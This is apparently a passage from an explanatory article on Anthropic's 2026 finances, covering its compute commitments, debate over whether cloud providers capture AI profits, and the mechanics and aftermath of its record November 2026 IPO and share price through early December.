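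Anthropic could also use the chips for safety research. Amodei says researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the danger. If safety experiments replaced the training of a more powerful model, the compute bill wouldn't rise. But the experiments wouldn't bring in revenue, so Anthropic would still have to pay the bill from sales of existing models or from its reserve.

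Anthropic has held back a model before. It restricted access to Mythos, which found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser, and Amodei said the decision hurt the company commercially. This is evidence that Anthropic will accept commercial harm to hold back a model. But compute was scarce in 2026, so the company had other uses for any chips it saved. The same decision could be harder in 2028, when Anthropic will have much larger bills and may have chips to spare.

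## Did the gap between revenue and spending spoil the share offering?

The gap didn't spoil Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, which was the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. The company sold more shares than it had proposed eight days earlier, and at a higher price. But the sale valued Anthropic at about a quarter less than the $2 trillion discussed in October, and within a week the shares were trading below their offer price. They then recovered, closing at about $121 on December 3, 46% above the offer price.

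### The column of October 19

The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO dreams may be eclipsed by the cloud*, questioned Silicon Valley's belief that whoever built the smartest AI system would rule the industry. Her argument starts from these premises:

- Building AI models is getting more expensive.
- Using them is getting cheaper.
- AI companies' revenue is still growing impressively, but more slowly.

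Olson concludes that power increasingly lies with Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which own the infrastructure and control the channels through which AI reaches customers. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, these companies can profit whether a business uses Claude, an older version of ChatGPT or a cheap open-weight model from China. She writes that the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean a bubble is bursting.

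The "cloud" in her headline is a pun on cloud companies. The line below it describes "a yawning gap between its revenue and capex" (a loose use of "capex", since Anthropic rents most of its machines). There are two separate worries here. Anthropic may be unable to pay for its computing power, and even if it can, the cloud companies may end up with most of the profit.

The column appeared before the Journal's $750 billion figure and Anthropic's public filing, so it wasn't a response to either.

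### Are the premises right?

Anthropic's accounts support the claim about the cost of building models. Its compute expense nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and most of the 2026 expense went to research. But revenue grew faster. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 40 cents per dollar of revenue on compute for purposes other than serving paying customers, down from more than a dollar a year earlier.

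Token prices are falling too, but up to mid-2026 Anthropic's cost of serving customers was falling relative to its revenue, so lower prices had not yet reduced its profit margin on sales.

Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, while its year-on-year growth was still speeding up until the summer. *We Are All Junior Talent Now*, a post on a venture investor's blog, gives an increase of 11.9 times for 2025 and 14 times for the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier. The quarterly comparison is the better warning sign because year-on-year growth still includes the spring surge.

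A shortage of computing power may explain part of the slowdown. Nick Patience, an industry analyst, cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. The survey doesn't measure how many sales Anthropic lost, because a customer who reaches a plan allowance can often pay for more.

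Three days before the column appeared, Parekh quoted The Information's view that each server Anthropic switches on sooner "could be wildly profitable". He estimated a $1.3 billion gain from opening capacity a month early. He expected Anthropic's capacity to grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and 9.5 in 2027. If scarce chips were holding sales back, growth should pick up as this capacity opens. If growth doesn't pick up, weaker demand becomes the more likely explanation.

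The best evidence for a slowdown came in December from OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Customers may have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, or businesses may be spending less on AI generally, which would hurt both companies. Anthropic's fourth-quarter results should help show which is happening.

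### Do the cloud companies win whichever model customers choose?

Even if all the premises are right, it follows only that model developers may earn less. The profit would pass to Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon only if they also kept their own prices up while some of their largest customers were under pressure.

They are in a good position to do so because Anthropic owes them at least $276.2 billion even if demand for Claude falls. Amazon and Google also keep part of what businesses pay for Claude through their platforms.

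Trouble at smaller suppliers could strengthen the large ones further. Patience reports that Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a lease deadline, and that up to $44.6 billion of business with Nscale depends on financing that Nscale hasn't yet found. Nvidia has said its support for such companies will be "disciplined and selective", and its commitments to them apply only once they have their own financing and their capacity is in operation. CoreWeave, another company that rents out AI chips, already has to offer investors a yield of about 15% on its unsecured bonds.

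If Anthropic lost both the Lambda and Nscale contracts and replaced them with capacity from the three large cloud companies, its minimum commitments to those companies would rise by more than a quarter. Patience thinks Anthropic's reliance on these companies gives them considerable influence over its costs, and therefore over what its customers pay.

A strong reply to Olson is that the cloud companies' order books depend on Anthropic paying. Anthropic's contract with Amazon makes up about 19% of the total that Amazon's cloud customers had agreed to spend as of September 30. Amazon has to build data centers before it can collect most of that money. If Anthropic ran out of cash, Amazon would be left with spare capacity and an unpaid bill.

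Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, and both recorded very large gains on them in a single quarter (Sirois, 2026, *How The Two BIggest Hyperscalers Stand to Benefit From Anthropic's IPO*). If customers abandoned Claude, both companies would therefore lose as investors and as suppliers. A cloud company can lose revenue even if the customer stays on its cloud, because a business that moves from Claude to a small open-weight model usually needs less computing power for the same work and pays less for it.

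This dependence was visible in share prices on December 4. As reports about OpenAI's revenue spread, shares in Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing power, fell to their lowest in more than three years. CoreWeave, another OpenAI supplier, was down 11.8% that afternoon, according to AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). Anthropic was down only 1%. Investors evidently thought a weak AI developer was bad news for the companies that build its data centers.

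Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon are less exposed than Oracle or CoreWeave because they have large, profitable businesses outside AI. They can also rent spare chips to other customers, unless the whole industry is shrinking. So Olson is probably right that they would survive a bad outcome more easily than Anthropic would, but they wouldn't necessarily do equally well whichever model wins.

### Distant profits and uncertain plans

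*Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), a second commentary, published in The Business Times the day after Anthropic released its prospectus, made a more modest claim and pointed to the prospectus's warnings of challenges. It began with Anthropic's revenue growth, from $376 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than McDonald's takes in.

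The forecast in its headline has held up so far, since Anthropic reported a third-quarter operating loss a week later. But distant profits needn't spoil a share sale, because investors in fast-growing companies usually pay for profits they expect years later.

If investors will pay 25 times annual profit for Anthropic once it matures, the company would need to earn roughly $60 billion a year after tax to justify the offer price, which values it at $1.5 trillion. That is about $76 billion before tax at the US federal rate of 21%. The revenue needed to earn that much depends on the operating margin.

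| Operating margin | Annual revenue needed |
| --- | --- |
| 15%, the adjusted margin in the third quarter of 2026 | about $506 billion |
| 25% | about $304 billion |
| 40% | about $190 billion |

With a 40% margin, Anthropic's forecast for 2028 would be enough. At the third-quarter margin, it would need revenue at more than seven times its third-quarter pace. The true requirement is higher in every row because investors also want a return for the years they wait.

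An analyst quoted by Dina after the Journal's report raised a different doubt, calling Anthropic's compute plans "highly uncertain". Anthropic's stated commitments soon rose above the Journal's total, but some of the plans remained uncertain because nearly a quarter of those commitments were terminable or conditional. The trouble at Lambda and Nscale shows why that matters. If those deals collapse, Anthropic will have smaller future bills but also less capacity to sell.

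### How Anthropic sold the shares

In an IPO, banks known as underwriters collect orders from investors during the roadshow. Each investor tells the banks how many shares it wants and roughly what it will pay. The night before trading begins, the company and the banks choose a price and divide the shares among the investors.

By November 11, a day after the roadshow began, investors had ordered several times as many shares as were on offer, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Parekh's *‘Cleared for Takeoff’ in AI* (2026). Such figures somewhat overstate demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order often ask for more than they want.

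Anthropic had proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $57.8 billion to $64.4 billion. It instead sold 980 million at $83, raising $81.3 billion. This broke SpaceX's June record of about $75 billion, as The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) reports. Anthropic was also the first major AI lab to hold an IPO, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

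The underwriters also had an option to buy another 147 million shares from Anthropic at the offer price. This is a common arrangement that works as follows:

1. The banks sell investors more shares than the main offering contains, usually up to 15% more.
2. If the price falls, the banks can buy the extra shares in the market. Their buying supports the price.
3. If the price rises, they use the option and buy the extra shares from the company.

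When the sale closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks had exercised the option in full. Each dollar amount in the table is the number of shares multiplied by the $83 price, then rounded.

| Shares sold | Number | Money raised before fees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By Anthropic in the main offering | 956.4 million | $79.4 billion |
| By existing shareholders | 23.6 million | $2.0 billion |
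| By Anthropic under the banks' option | 147.0 million | $12.2 billion |
| Whole public offering | 1,127.0 million | $93.5 billion |
| By Anthropic in a private placement | 313.3 million | $26.0 billion |
| Everything | 1,440.3 million | $119.5 billion |

About $117.6 billion went to Anthropic and $2.0 billion to existing shareholders. Early investors and employees therefore sold very little in the offering, and Anthropic can use nearly all the money to pay its bills.

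Google's part in the private placement may reduce the funding it had already promised Anthropic by up to $10 billion. If it does, the sale added as little as $107.6 billion to the money Anthropic could already count on or request.

The $117.6 billion would pay about 20 months of compute bills at the rate due in the 12 months after September 30, but only about one year at the average rate from late 2027 through 2030. With the extra shares included, Anthropic would have about $10 billion left at the end of 2030 in the earlier scenario where revenue stops growing. It can now withstand a much longer revenue shortfall, but it needs revenue from customers to pay for most of its commitments.

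#### Was $1.5 trillion a disappointment?

The caption to Olson's column gives a target valuation of $2 trillion. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others had the right to receive later. A valuation of $2 trillion would have required a price of about $111 a share.

Worries about compute bills may have made investors cautious and lowered the price. Interest rates and a fall in AI shares are also plausible causes, and companies often set the price low so that the shares rise on the first day. The price alone is not enough to separate these effects. Anthropic's backers had also expressed their hope for $2 trillion before investors saw its public accounts, and $1.5 trillion was still 55% above the company's May valuation of $965 billion.

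### The share price up to December 4

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, briefly valuing the company at about $2 trillion. Reuters' *Anthropic hits $2 trillion market value in IPO debut; major indexes fall* (2026) reports that this was slightly more than SpaceX was worth at its first trade. The price fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day.

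Anthropic would have raised about $15.6 billion more if it had sold its shares in the public offering at that closing price. By that measure, $83 was too low, but after the next few days it looked reasonable or even high.

| 2026 | Price | Compared with $83 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | up 34% |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | up 17% |
| Following week, lowest | $73.85 | down 11% |
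| November 30, close | $106.45 | up 28% |
| December 2, afternoon | $109.92 | up 32% |
| December 3, close | about $121 | up 46% |

The shares fell by more than 10% at one point on their second day of trading. Cathie Wood's investment firm, ARK, still bought $90.8 million of them, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*. "We're climbing a wall of worry," Wood said. Many investors saw Anthropic as a proxy for the whole AI sector, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic shares slide 9% after record IPO*, so some of the selling had little to do with the company's own finances.

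The price first fell below the $83 IPO price on November 24. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) quotes one analyst who called this "the real price discovery" and reports that the brokerages Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive. By then the underwriters had used their option to buy extra shares from Anthropic, so they had less reason to buy in the market. This left the price with less support than new shares often get in their first weeks.

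The shares recovered even faster. They rose 10.98% on November 27, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports, and 15.9% on the next trading day, November 30. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives that day's closing price and the previous week's low. Other AI shares also rose. In the week to December 2, Anthropic gained 34%, CoreWeave 23%, and Nebius, a company similar to CoreWeave, 18%, according to Moadel's *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (2026).

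On December 3 the shares rose another 8.3% to a record close, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). The German article *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) gives the price as about $121. The shares briefly traded higher the next day before falling back.

Published valuations of Anthropic from December 3 differ by more than $600 billion. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) puts the company at nearly $2.2 trillion, while 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) puts it at $1.57 trillion. The share prices they used were only about 3% apart, so most of the gap comes from the number of shares counted. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 18 billion shares for the French figure and 13 billion for the Chinese one. The lower count probably leaves out shares that people have a right to receive but don't yet own. The $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer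 price is also based on about 18 billion shares, so it should be compared with the $2.2 trillion figure. On that basis, Anthropic had passed the $2 trillion discussed in October.

### Why a high share price doesn't settle the matter

Investors could read the size and rough timing of the compute bills before they bought, and they still ordered more shares than Anthropic was selling. This is strong evidence that they were willing to finance a company whose bills far exceeded its revenue.

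The offer price is much weaker evidence that Anthropic will be able to pay. Suppose a share has a 70% chance of being worth $120 and a 30% chance of being worth nothing. Its average value is $84, so an investor with many other shares might reasonably pay $83 for it. Investors could therefore accept the offer price even if they saw a substantial risk of failure.

Between the low in late November and the close on December 3, the share price rose 64%. That added about $850 billion to Anthropic's value, nearly as much as the total of its signed commitments. But the company had published its third-quarter results before the IPO and the fourth quarter hadn't ended, so investors were reacting to other news or to one another, rather than to new accounts.

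The price also comes from trading in a small part of the company. The public offering covered only about 6% of Anthropic's shares, and many other holders can't sell for 180 days, a period that ends in mid-May 2027 if it runs from the pricing date. Moadel notes that sales by these holders could put a large number of shares on the market, and that the chief financial officer has already sold $75 million of stock. In early December, 14 of the 17 analysts he counts still recommended buying, and the average target price was about $131.

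A high share price does help Anthropic pay its bills, because it can raise the same amount by selling fewer new shares. To raise another $50 billion at $121 a share, it would need to issue about 413 million shares, or 2.3% of the company. At $73.85, it would need to issue about 677 million, or 3.8%. But Anthropic would need this money most if its revenue stopped growing, and the share price would probably fall sharply then. New investors would ask for a much larger part of the company.
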